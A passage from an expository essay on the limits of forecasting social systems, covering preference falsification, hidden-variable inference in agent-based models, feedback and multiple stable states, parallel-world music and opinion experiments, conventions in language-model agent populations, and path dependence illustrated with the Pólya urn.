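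Kuran's explanation starts from the difference between a private preference, which a person would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which the person expresses openly. He calls the practice of expressing a false one preference falsification. Let $x$ be someone's private preference, on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and let $S$ be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides with the opposition in public if

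$$R_1(S) + N(x) > R_0(1-S) + N(1-x).$$

$R_1$ and $R_0$ are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with that side's support. $N$ is the satisfaction of speaking one's mind, which is greatest when the public position matches the private one. Nobody in the model acts to change the regime, because one person's influence is negligible.

In the simplest case, each reward equals the side's share of support and $N(z) = z$. The condition then reduces to $S > 1 - x$, which is a threshold like Granovetter's. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 joins the opposition if they expect it to have more than 20 per cent support. If everyone in a country has a preference of 0.8, the government is deeply unpopular, but nobody opposes it publicly while they expect the opposition to have less than 20 per cent support. If a minor event raises that expectation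 to 21 per cent, everyone changes sides. Old grievances then come into the open, and historians can use them to argue that the revolution was inevitable.

Kuran's article appeared in April 1989. By the end of the year, communist governments across Eastern Europe had lost power, and *Now out of Never* (1991) applied his theory to their fall. At his request, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. According to an essay on the Soviet collapse in The New York Review of Books, 5 per cent answered yes, 18 per cent answered yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent had not expected it at all. People tend to overestimate afterwards what they foresaw, so more people were probably surprised than the poll shows.

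Private preferences in Eastern Europe could be measured to some extent. Czechoslovakia's government ran opinion polls and told its researchers not to show the results even to friends. If Kuran is right, publishing an honest poll could have set off the revolution, because each citizen would have learned how many others wanted change. Measuring private preferences in public would change how people behave, whereas a blood test for immunity would not.

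Knowing people's preferences would not have been enough for a forecast, because in Kuran's model people also act on what they expect others to do. In *The Independent Review*, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. An outsider who based a forecast on the true chance would have underestimated the protests.

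Some observers did see trouble coming in the Soviet Union. Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, point to a 1969 book on the country's future in which six of the fourteen articles treated collapse as a serious possibility, though not an immediate one. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet data to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. Lipset and Bence argue that most specialists disregarded such signs for political reasons. Many on the right thought the regime was too oppressive to fall from within, and many on the left thought it was improving.

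If Lipset and Bence are right, hidden variables explain only part of the failure to foresee the Soviet collapse, because evidence that the system was fragile was available. That evidence did not show when or how the system would break. The dissident Andrei Amalrik, for example, whose 1969 book asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, expected a war with China to bring the crisis. Lipset and Bence do not think anyone should have predicted the actions of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. They object that in 1987 nearly all Western experts ruled out a change of system instead of leaving the possibility open.

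The essay in The New York Review of Books objects that Kuran's theory permits any prediction or none, which is partly fair. Under the theory, a silent population may be either content or about to revolt, and nobody can tell which without data on private preferences. But researchers can test the theory's implication that a poll with guaranteed anonymity would show more discontent than people express in public. Another weakness is that Kuran deliberately limited his 1989 study to revolutions that nobody anticipated, so his cases show that such surprises happen, but not how often observers see a revolution coming or how often a hated regime survives.

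### Inferring hidden variables from the data they leave behind

People's behaviour may reveal what they hide or do not report. Researchers can often obtain average house prices and numbers of sales for each neighbourhood, but not the residents' incomes. In *On learning agent-based models from data*, Monti, Pangallo and colleagues (2023) tried to infer incomes from house prices, using an agent-based model of a city in which buyers prefer neighbourhoods with rich residents and richer buyers can pay more. Two neighbourhoods with the same prices today may develop differently because different people live in them, and an observer who sees only the prices could mistake this for a lasting effect of their different pasts.

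The method has six steps:

1. Simplify the simulation until it is possible to calculate its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given any values of the hidden variables. The original model matched buyers and sellers in an auction, with far too many possible sequences of bids to calculate. Monti and colleagues counted the people in each income class instead of following individuals, and replaced the auction with a rule that makes higher bidders more likely to succeed.
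2. Guess how many people of each income class lived in each neighbourhood at the start.
3. Take the prices and sales of the first period and calculate how probable each possible mix of buyers is, given that guess.
4. Adjust the guess to make the observed prices and sales more probable, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it settles.
5. Add the buyers to each neighbourhood's residents, subtract the sellers, and go on to the next period.
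6. After the last period, return to the first and go through the whole record again, because later prices carry information about who lived there earlier.

Steps 3 and 4 are a standard statistical procedure called expectation maximisation, which works here because prices reflect who is buying. For example, if rich buyers pay 300,000 for a home, poorer buyers pay 200,000, and ten homes in a neighbourhood sell for an average of 260,000, then six of the ten buyers were rich. These sale prices are much weaker evidence about the hundreds of residents who did not move.

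Monti and colleagues tested the method on artificial histories of a city with five neighbourhoods, three income classes and 20 periods, giving it only the prices, the sales and the model's general settings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the method scored 0.95 for prices, 0.74 for the mix of buyers and only 0.28 for the mix of residents. A model can therefore reproduce the visible data closely while being badly wrong about the hidden part. The score for residents rose to 0.57 when the simplified model itself had generated the data.

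Better knowledge of the residents also improved forecasts. Monti and colleagues used several methods to estimate who lived where at period 20, ran the model for five more periods from each estimate, and compared the results with the true average course. Their method gave the best forecasts of both prices and sales. Two cruder methods forecast the number of sales less accurately than assuming that nothing would change, so a simulation that starts from the wrong hidden state can be worse than no simulation.

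The test was favourable because the forecasts came from the same model that had generated the data, and averaging over 100 runs had removed the effect of chance. Monti and colleagues used only artificial data because they would have had no true incomes to check against in a real city.

Even so, inference sometimes failed. In some cases several starting distributions of residents made the observed prices and sales equally probable, so the residents were not identifiable and the method could settle on the wrong distribution. *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models* (2023) describes a computational obstacle: fitting methods that improve a guess by many small adjustments run into difficulty because agents make discrete choices, such as whether to buy. A slight change in a hidden variable may alter nobody's choice, and then the result doesn't show which way to adjust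 the variable. Monti and colleagues conclude that modellers should include only as much randomness as their data can support, with some observable quantity to determine each hidden one.

Later work extends the approach to harder cases. *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2024) replaces the exact likelihood with an approximation, so that researchers can fit models whose many hidden categories make an exact calculation impossible. *PhysicsAgentABM* (2026) infers hidden states for clusters of similar agents instead of individuals, and compares the results with real data in three fields. In epidemiology, the researchers take each person's date of infection from clinical records and mark the person as exposed for the five to seven days before it. This tests the states of individuals, though it relies on an assumed incubation period. In finance, they compare each agent's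 hidden state with whether the S&P 500 share index rose, fell or stayed flat that day. This provides little evidence about any particular investor, because many people sell on days when the index rises.

*Automatic Calibration Framework of Agent-Based Models for Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters* (2022) fitted unobservable quantities, such as people's willingness to pay, in a model of South Korea's housing market. The average error fell from 76.5 per cent with hand-chosen settings to 21.9 per cent with fitted ones. As with the Shenzhen stock, the closer fit does not prove that the fitted values are correct.

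### Which hidden variables better data could remove

How far the second premise, that decisive variables go unmeasured, would survive better data depends on the variable:

| Hidden variable | Data that would help | What would stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of drivers who follow an app | The navigation company's records | Very little |
| Incomes in each neighbourhood | Tax records | Undeclared income and recent changes |
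| Share of people immune to a disease | Blood tests on a random sample | Sampling and testing error |
| Private political preferences | Anonymous surveys | Views of people who distrust the survey |
| Thresholds for joining a riot | The order in which people joined earlier riots | Thresholds in a situation nobody has faced |
| Who will be in the square on a given evening | Records of earlier crowds | The particular people who come |

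Cost, law and privacy make app use and incomes hard to observe. *Calibrating Agent-based Models to Microdata with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that fitting a model becomes much simpler when researchers have detailed records of individuals over time. Even when such records exist, forecasters may not have access to them, because a navigation company or a tax office may have good reasons not to share them.

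Better data on immunity and political preferences would reduce the error without removing it, and whether the remaining error matters depends on the system. If the thresholds in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 12, the crowd would not riot, and an error of one point in the pollster's estimate would not change the forecast. Near 12.2, an error of a quarter of a point can change the outcome. A forecaster who doesn't know the true value can find out which case applies by running the model across the plausible ones.

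Thresholds are the hardest of the measurable quantities to estimate because, according to Granovetter, they depend on the situation. A person's riot threshold is not fixed from year to year, and the arrival of police can change it within an hour. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide only when the new situation resembles the old one.

No amount of data would show in advance exactly who will come to the square, but better data would still support a probabilistic forecast. Someone who knew every resident's threshold in Granovetter's city could calculate that about half of its crowds will produce at most one rioter, but could not tell whether a particular crowd will be one of them.

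## Identical local rules with different outcomes

A forecaster in Granovetter's city does not know who will come to the square. In some systems, the forecast would fail even if the forecaster knew that, as well as everyone's opinions and the rules they follow. The same people, following the same rules from the same starting point, can reach opposite outcomes if chance produces a small early difference that the system then amplifies.

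Positive feedback enlarges the difference, because a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. If one of two neighbouring restaurants happens to have a few more diners, passers-by may assume it is better and go in, which makes it look better still. Negative feedback has the opposite effect. In the toy traffic model, each extra car slows a road and so discourages other drivers from using it.

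### Asking three other people

Suppose 1,000 people each use one of two messaging apps, A and B, which are equally good. Once a week, everyone asks three random others which app they use and adopts the majority's choice. If $x$ is the share of people using A, the chance that all three use A is $x^3$, and the chance that exactly two do is $3x^2(1-x)$. The expected share in the following week is therefore

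$$x_{t+1} = x_t^3 + 3x_t^2(1-x_t) = 3x_t^2 - 2x_t^3.$$

Here is what the formula gives for two starting shares that are only four points apart:

| Week | A starts at 52% | A starts at 48% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

To see why, let $d$ be A's distance from an even split, so that $x = 0.5 + d$. The formula then becomes $d_{t+1} = 1.5d_t - 2d_t^3$. While $d$ is small, the second term is tiny and the distance grows by about half each week, from 2 percentage points to 3 and then to 4.5.

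If exactly 50 per cent of people use A, the formula predicts no change. But it gives only the average result, and 1,000 people who each ask three random others will rarely match it exactly. With an even split, each person is equally likely to end up with either app, so the number choosing A varies like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, about 16 people, or 1.6 percentage points. After one week, A's share has typically moved a point or two from 50 per cent, and the feedback enlarges the gap. About a dozen weeks later everyone uses the same app, and which one it is depends on chance. Averaged over many runs, A's final share would be 50 per cent, although each run ends at either 0 or 100 per cent.

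Chance can also overturn a small initial lead. If A starts with 520 of the 1,000 users, B still wins in about 8 per cent of runs. In a city of a million people the random shifts in share are about thirty times smaller, so A would practically always win from 52 per cent. The outcome then depends on the starting share, a hidden variable that a poll of 1,000 people estimates with a standard error of 1.6 points, too large to distinguish reliably between 51 and 49 per cent.

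Some models of public opinion work similarly. In the model from *Unanimity, Coexistence, and Rigidity*, people first choose between two options for their own reasons, then argue about the choice in small groups over lunch or coffee or on the way to work. These repeated discussions eventually produce a collective opinion.

### Multiple stable states

The state in which everyone uses A is stable because the population returns to it after a small disturbance. If 50 of the 1,000 people switched to B, about seven would be using B a week later, and most likely nobody the week after. Everyone using B is stable for the same reason. An even split is also a balance point, but an unstable one, because a small shift toward either option tends to grow.

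A system has multiple stable states if the same rules allow several end states, each of which persists once reached. The starting points that lead to an end state are its basin of attraction. The basin for "everyone uses A" consists of all starting shares of A above 50 per cent, although chance can change the outcome close to that boundary.

How accurate a forecast can be in such a system depends on when it is made. Nobody can say which app will win at an even split, but the outcome is almost certain once A has 60 per cent. A forecaster in week 4 can predict the state in week 20 better than the exact share in week 6, whereas in most forecasting problems the distant future is harder to predict than next week.

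Positive feedback produces several stable states only if it is strong enough. Suppose that only a fraction $q$ of people ask others each week, while the rest toss a coin. A small lead is then multiplied each week by $1.5q$ instead of 1.5. If 60 per cent of people ask others, the factor is 0.9, so any lead shrinks and the population settles near an even split wherever it started. If 80 per cent do, the factor is 1.2, and the population settles at about 85 or 15 per cent. There are two stable states only when more than two-thirds of people ask others. A forecaster who overestimates how much people copy one another could therefore expect two possible outcomes where there is only one.

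### Chaos and sandpiles

In a chaotic system small differences also grow, but the system never settles. A standard example is the rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, which involves no chance. If one run starts at 40.0 per cent and another at 40.1 per cent, they are at 30 and 99.7 per cent after ten steps, and both keep fluctuating. On average, an error doubles at each step, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three steps. With the messaging apps, by contrast, starting shares of 52.0 and 52.1 per cent lead to the same outcome, and a measurement error matters only if it puts the share on the wrong side of 50.

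In *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, Sornette (2008) argues that chaos does not make complex systems unpredictable in general. He notes that scientists rarely need every detail, and that large-scale features often remain predictable when the details do not. For example, the weather is sensitive to tiny disturbances, yet meteorologists can predict some large-scale patterns over months or years.

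His main example is a study by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. One of these automata, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so in general the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and looked for rules that governed the blocks. For rule 110, they found a much simpler system whose behaviour they could predict. The messaging apps are a smaller example of this, because a forecaster in week 4 can name the winning app without knowing what any particular person will do.

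In the sandpile model, grains of sand fall one at a time onto a grid. When a cell holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains that reach the edge fall off. At first little happens, but eventually the pile reaches a state where the next grain may do nothing or may set off an avalanche across the whole grid. Paolucci and colleagues use the model to illustrate what FuturICT could and could not forecast. A large avalanche is bound to happen, but, as in their example of traffic breakdowns, nobody can reliably say when. They conclude that a policy to prevent large avalanches should change the mechanism that brings the pile to this state rather than try to manage particular grains.

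Forecasting the messaging apps means predicting which of two end states the population will reach. A sandpile has no final state, so the forecaster has to predict when the next large avalanche will come.

Some researchers think that, as with avalanches in a sandpile, a large earthquake is a small one that did not stop, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette admits that nobody had found a reliable way to predict earthquakes, but he thinks the analogy is too pessimistic for some other crises. He argues that financial crashes come from specific mechanisms that amplify price movements, rather than being larger versions of ordinary losses, and that these mechanisms may leave detectable signs beforehand. He mentions published advance predictions of crashes, but his examples come largely from research he was involved in, and a few successes are weak evidence without a count of false warnings.

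### A music market with eight histories

Nobody can rerun the history of a real society, so for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market and ran several copies of it in parallel. Their website offered 48 songs by little-known bands, which visitors could listen to, rate and then download free. The 14,341 participants were mostly recruited through a website popular with teenagers.

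The researchers assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so they differed only in who happened to arrive and in what order.

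To measure how far the worlds diverged, the researchers calculated each song's share of all downloads in each world. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, the song's unpredictability is the average difference between its shares over all 28 pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|.$$

A song with 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 6 per cent in another contributes a difference of four percentage points for that pair of worlds. The worlds would differ somewhat even without social influence, because two groups of 700 people never have quite the same tastes. The first experiment recorded only about 830 downloads in each world, roughly 17 per song. So the researchers split the independent group in two at random, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times to obtain a baseline.

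Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the songs in the eight worlds appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. In both versions, the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the two halves of the independent group did, and popular songs were more dominant in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second version. They concluded that experts fail to predict hits because the outcome is partly undetermined when people influence one another, and that no amount of information about the songs or the audience would remove the uncertainty.

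Quality, measured by a song's share of downloads in the independent group, still limited the possible results. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while middling songs varied most in rank. A forecaster could therefore have ruled out a few results for each song, but could not have named the winner with any confidence.

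Comparisons between the two versions are less well controlled than comparisons within each. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, women and girls made up 36 per cent of participants in the first version and 74 per cent in the second, although the researchers doubted that this had much effect. The second version also changed the songs' positions on the screen and made their popularity more visible. Later experiments separated these two changes. In one of them, an item's position had twice as much effect as social influence, according to a review of this research in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021).

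*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses a mathematical model to study the order in which a music website lists songs. If the site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, social influence still turns some into blockbusters, but the market becomes predictable because the blockbusters are the best songs. The site's owner can therefore make the market more or less predictable by changing this one rule. To list songs by quality, however, the owner first has to find out which are best, for example by recording how often people download a song after listening to it.

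Epstein and colleagues repeated the music experiment with pictures. Between April and June 2020, 10,657 people used their website, which showed images of imaginary animals that an AI system made by blending real ones. Participants could not have seen these animals before, whereas there was a worry that some already knew songs in the music experiment. The researchers created 16 worlds, four for each combination of two conditions: whether people could see earlier votes, and whether the pictures appeared as a ranked list or scattered across the screen. Social influence again led to unpredictable markets with a few big winners. It also led participants in some worlds to develop distinct tastes, which increased variety overall.

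In one replication, a supervised laboratory experiment with only ten songs, social influence had no detectable effect. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to participants having time to try all ten, which meant they didn't need other people's choices to decide where to start. An analysis of the original music data supports this explanation. Download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. So the feedback in these markets works mainly by directing attention, and it is strongest where there are too many options for anyone to try them all.

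### Political parties that change sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, used parallel worlds to test whether political opinions are less arbitrary than tastes in music. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements about unfamiliar issues "that might become future controversies", such as robot lawyers and professional jurors. In eight of the ten worlds, but not in the other two, participants saw which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree.

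Information about the parties more than doubled the gap between them and made its direction unpredictable. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in some worlds and Republicans in others. The chance that the parties had swapped sides on any issue between any two worlds was 49 per cent. In one world most Democrats supported a statement about students' character that most Republicans opposed, while in four other worlds it was the other way round.

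The first people to answer best predicted the final pattern. Across issues and worlds, the gap between the parties among the first ten participants had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence, which measures how much each issue naturally appealed to either party, had a correlation of only 0.18. (Elsewhere the paper gives the second figure as 0.43, still well below 0.67.) As with the messaging apps, the outcome was hard to predict beforehand and much easier once the process was under way.

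The worlds also differed in which political opinions went together. On average, the pattern of correlations between issues in one world accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in the pattern in another. Someone who lived in a single world would see parties with settled sets of positions, and might look for a deep principle that connected those positions.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would agree with each statement, then gave their own opinions. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. In 38 per cent of cases participants predicted the opposite of what earlier answers suggested, probably because a preliminary task had made them think about the content by asking them to explain the parties' positions. Natural appeal now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten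 participants did (0.42), so a prompt to think about the issue was probably enough to make the system more predictable.

These results apply to issues on which people have no firm views. Macy and colleagues deliberately chose statements about such issues, and they do not claim that positions on abortion, for example, arose by chance.

### Conventions among language models

Two worlds of human participants never contain exactly the same people, but experiments with AI systems can remove this difference. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used populations of 24 agents, all copies of the same large language model with the same instructions. At each step, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last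 five encounters. The instructions did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger population.

Every population converged on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents took about as long. The letter differed between runs, so identical agents with identical rules again reached different end states.

But some letters won much more often than others across runs, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference in their first encounter. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues simplified the game to two letters, Q and M. With one model, agents chose M 51 per cent of the time in the first encounter, which is consistent with no preference, and 56 per cent by the third. The model responded differently to the two letters once there was a history. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per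 cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Positive feedback then enlarged the small preference for M.

In such a system, some end states are more likely than others, and a forecaster can estimate the odds by running the simulation many times. Testing single agents would not have revealed these odds. The researchers also measured how firmly each convention held by adding agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter, before the rest switched. With one model, the population abandoned the weaker letter even without such agents, so agreement on that letter was not stable.

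Some researchers doubt that these experiments show conventions emerging. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites a critique that the results look the same as data leakage, meaning that a model may be repeating patterns from its training text, and a published reply. The dispute matters for using the agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less for the point that copies of one model ended up with different letters, which is true whether or not the model had learned from descriptions of such games.

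*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the parallel-worlds music experiment with eight worlds of 720 language-model agents, which recommend songs instead of downloading them. It uses the same measure of unpredictability as Salganik and colleagues and finds that these systems are prone to herding and runaway cascades. Websites that rely on such agents for recommendations could therefore experience the same kind of feedback as the teenagers in the 2004 experiment.

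### Crowds that correct themselves

These experiments all suggest that the effects of early accidents can last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that they usually don't, at least when people see only what others have chosen and are free to choose differently.

Van de Rijt considers people who choose one after another between option A and a better option B, where "better" means that most people would choose B if they knew nothing about others' choices. If A has a lead by accident, the lead can last only if the next person's chance of choosing A is at least as high as A's share so far. In his example, 15 per cent of people would choose A by themselves, but 95 per cent of the first choosers happen to take it. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55 per cent of them will choose A.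 This is still a majority, but it lowers A's share, so the people after them feel less pressure to choose A and do so less often, until B eventually takes the lead.

Van de Rijt then looked at six earlier studies and found this pattern in each. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. They gave the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time, which textbooks cite as proof of conformity. But if just one of the others gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9 per cent. If everyone supports an error at first but only 37 per cent of newcomers adopt it, the error cannot survive for long.

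He also reanalysed the music experiments. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, and calculated how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched their ranking by quality. These are the averages over the eight worlds, with a benchmark that shows how close the match would be in a sample of similar size without any social influence:

| Version of the experiment | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark for later half |
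| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Songs in random positions | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In the first version, the correction was almost complete by the end. In the second, which looks more like a real music chart, it was further from complete, and in one of the eight worlds the match became worse. This seems to conflict with the supplement to the original study, which reports that unpredictability was fairly stable over time. But the supplement measured differences in songs' shares of downloads, whereas van de Rijt compared rankings. He accepts that social influence makes the size of a success unpredictable, but claims that in the long run the better song will usually be ahead.

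None of the earlier experiments had run long enough to settle, so a new one used longer sequences of choices. In it, 5,068 people answered seven questions, such as which of two wallpapers they preferred or which of two film stars they would prefer as president. The researcher gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead of about 93 per cent to 7. The first 100 people chose it about half the time, and later ones less often. By the end, the other option had a majority in all seven cases.

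About 550 of the participants could see only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, so they had no choice if both had picked the same one. Under this restriction, the inferior option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Van de Rijt concludes that bad options usually persist in real life because people never come across the alternatives, or because they would lose out by leaving the majority, as with technologies that become more useful as more people have them. This agrees with the finding that feedback in the music market worked by directing attention.

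Macy and colleagues responded in their paper the same year. They thought the music worlds had corrected themselves because visitors saw exact download counts, so each person who chose an unpopular song made it look slightly more popular to the next visitor. Their own participants saw only which party was ahead, and a single dissenter does not change that unless the parties are almost level. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike, though they could not rule out that this would eventually happen. They also argued that their design was closer to real life, where people often know which party supports a policy but rarely know by how much.

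### How strong the feedback has to be

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, 2024) explains why the experiments disagree. It describes a crowd by its influence curve, $f(x)$, the probability that the next person chooses the less appealing option A when A's share so far is $x$. In the long run A's share settles where the curve crosses the line $f(x) = x$ from above. If $f(0.8) = 0.6$, for example, an 80 per cent share shrinks, because only 60 per cent of newcomers choose A. A can keep a majority only if the curve lies above the line at some share above 50 per cent.

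Two numbers are usually enough to tell whether the less appealing option, A, can hold a lasting majority over B. The first, $d$, is the difference in appeal, measured as how much more likely people are to choose B than A when both are equally popular. The second, $M$, which the researchers call the marginal majority effect, is the jump in the probability of choosing A when A goes from just behind to just ahead. They proved that A can hold a lasting majority if $M > d$.

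Suppose 45 per cent of people would choose A if both options were equally popular, so $d$ is 10 points. If $M$ is 20 points, 35 per cent choose A when it is slightly behind and 55 per cent when it is slightly ahead, so once A leads, its share can settle at about 55 per cent. If $M$ were only 6 points, 48 per cent would choose A when it was slightly ahead, and the lead would disappear.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated $M$ and $d$ for the questions in van de Rijt's experiment, that of Macy and colleagues, and a third with 30 trivia questions. The less appealing option ended with a majority in at least one world in 27 of the 28 cases where $M$ was larger than $d$, and in 5 of the 29 where it was not. This happened for 19 of the 20 statements in the experiment on political opinions. It never happened in van de Rijt's experiment, because the questions with a strong majority effect also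 had one clearly more appealing option. Both sides had therefore interpreted their own results correctly, but they had studied crowds on opposite sides of the boundary where $M$ equals $d$.

Some of the 27 majorities might not have lasted in longer trials, since each trivia trial had only 100 participants. But estimating the curves from one part of the data and testing them on another gave similar results. A forecaster could estimate $M$ and $d$ in a pilot study and learn whether the less appealing option has any chance of a lasting majority. The pilot would not show whether it will get one, because that depends on who happens to choose first.

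## History dependence

A system is history dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events, including small chance ones, as when a majority depends on who happened to choose first. Social scientists often call this path dependence, a term that spread through a short article about typewriters, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). David used it for sequences of economic change in which events in the distant past, some of them accidents, have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

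The political scientist Scott Page complains that "path dependence" has become a fashionable way of saying that history matters. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) therefore classifies processes according to which parts of the past affect the next event, and whether the past affects the long run or only particular events along the way.

### Which parts of the past matter

| What the next event depends on | Page's term | Example |
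| --- | --- | --- |
| The present state, out of a fixed and finite number of states | State dependence | Two parties take turns at the top of the ballot paper |
| Which events have occurred, in whatever order | "Phat" dependence | A juror counts how many others have voted guilty |
| Which events have occurred, and in what order | Path dependence | A juror also cares who voted before whom |

In "phat" dependence, named with an anagram of "path", past events still matter but their order does not. The type of dependence determines how much a forecaster has to know. Last year's order is enough to predict the ballot paper. Predicting the first juror requires a running count of the votes, and predicting the second requires the whole sequence.

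Page also separates outcome dependence, in which the past affects what happens at a particular time, from equilibrium dependence, in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes. In early Stuart England, men took turns holding a seat in Parliament without any real contest. Who held it in a given year depended on who had held it before, but in the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. The discovery of gold in California affected which parts of the American West filled up first, though settlers would probably have gone west without it.

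Outcome dependence is very common and does little harm to long-term forecasts. The claim that history limits long-term prediction requires equilibrium dependence, which is harder to establish.

### The Pólya urn

The standard example of equilibrium dependence is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

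The first draw is equally likely to be red or white. If it is red, another red ball is added, so the urn holds two reds and a white, and the chance of red on the next draw rises to two in three. But each new ball changes the red share less than the one before. The first ball added moves it by 17 percentage points, and the hundred-and-first by less than one. The share therefore settles, but at a different value in each new urn.

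Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely. To see why, consider four draws. The chance of three reds followed by a white is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac15 = \tfrac1{20}.$$

The chance of a white followed by three reds is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac24 \times \tfrac35$, which is also 1 in 20. The order makes no difference, so the urn is phat-dependent and not path-dependent in Page's strict sense. Four orders contain exactly one white, so the chance of drawing exactly one white is 1 in 5. The chances of drawing zero, one, two and four reds are also 1 in 5 each. More generally, after $n$ draws each of the $n+1$ possible numbers of reds is equally likely.

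A forecaster who has to name the final red share before the first draw can do no better than 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After $k$ reds in $n$ draws, the expected final share is

$$m = \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{with standard deviation} \quad \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}.$$

For an urn in which 80 per cent of the draws happen to be red, the forecast develops like this:

| Draws so far | Reds so far | Expected final red share | Standard deviation |
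| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

More than half of the uncertainty disappears in the first ten draws, but the forecaster can only wait for them. Inspecting the urn more closely would not have improved the first forecast, because its contents were already known exactly. Chaotic systems differ in this respect, because measuring their starting point more precisely makes it possible to forecast further ahead.

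The order of draws also matters if one ball is added after the first draw, two after the second, four after the third and so on. A red followed by a white then leaves two reds and three whites, while a white followed by a red leaves three reds and two whites. A forecaster who knew only that each colour had come up once could not tell whether the chance of red on the next draw was 40 or 60 per cent.

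### When the past washes out

If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the urn, history has no long-run effect. The past still affects each draw, but any excess of red makes the next ball added more likely to be white, so the share of red always returns to one half.

More generally, the ergodic theorem gives conditions under which the starting point cannot matter in the long run. The system must have a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other. It then has only one long-run distribution of outcomes. So anyone who claims that history has a lasting effect has to say which condition fails. In Pólya's urn, the number of possible states grows without limit. Among the 1,000 people who copy the majority's messaging app, nobody can return to app B once everyone uses A.

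The theorem can hold and still be of no use for prediction. If a fifth of those 1,000 people toss a coin each week instead of asking others, either app can overtake the other, and over an infinite time each would lead half the time. But an app with 85 per cent of users would typically keep its lead for far longer than the age of the universe before a run of unlucky tosses ended it. In a group of ten friends, the lead would change often. Page accepts that an equilibrium is meaningless as a prediction if it takes too long to arrive.

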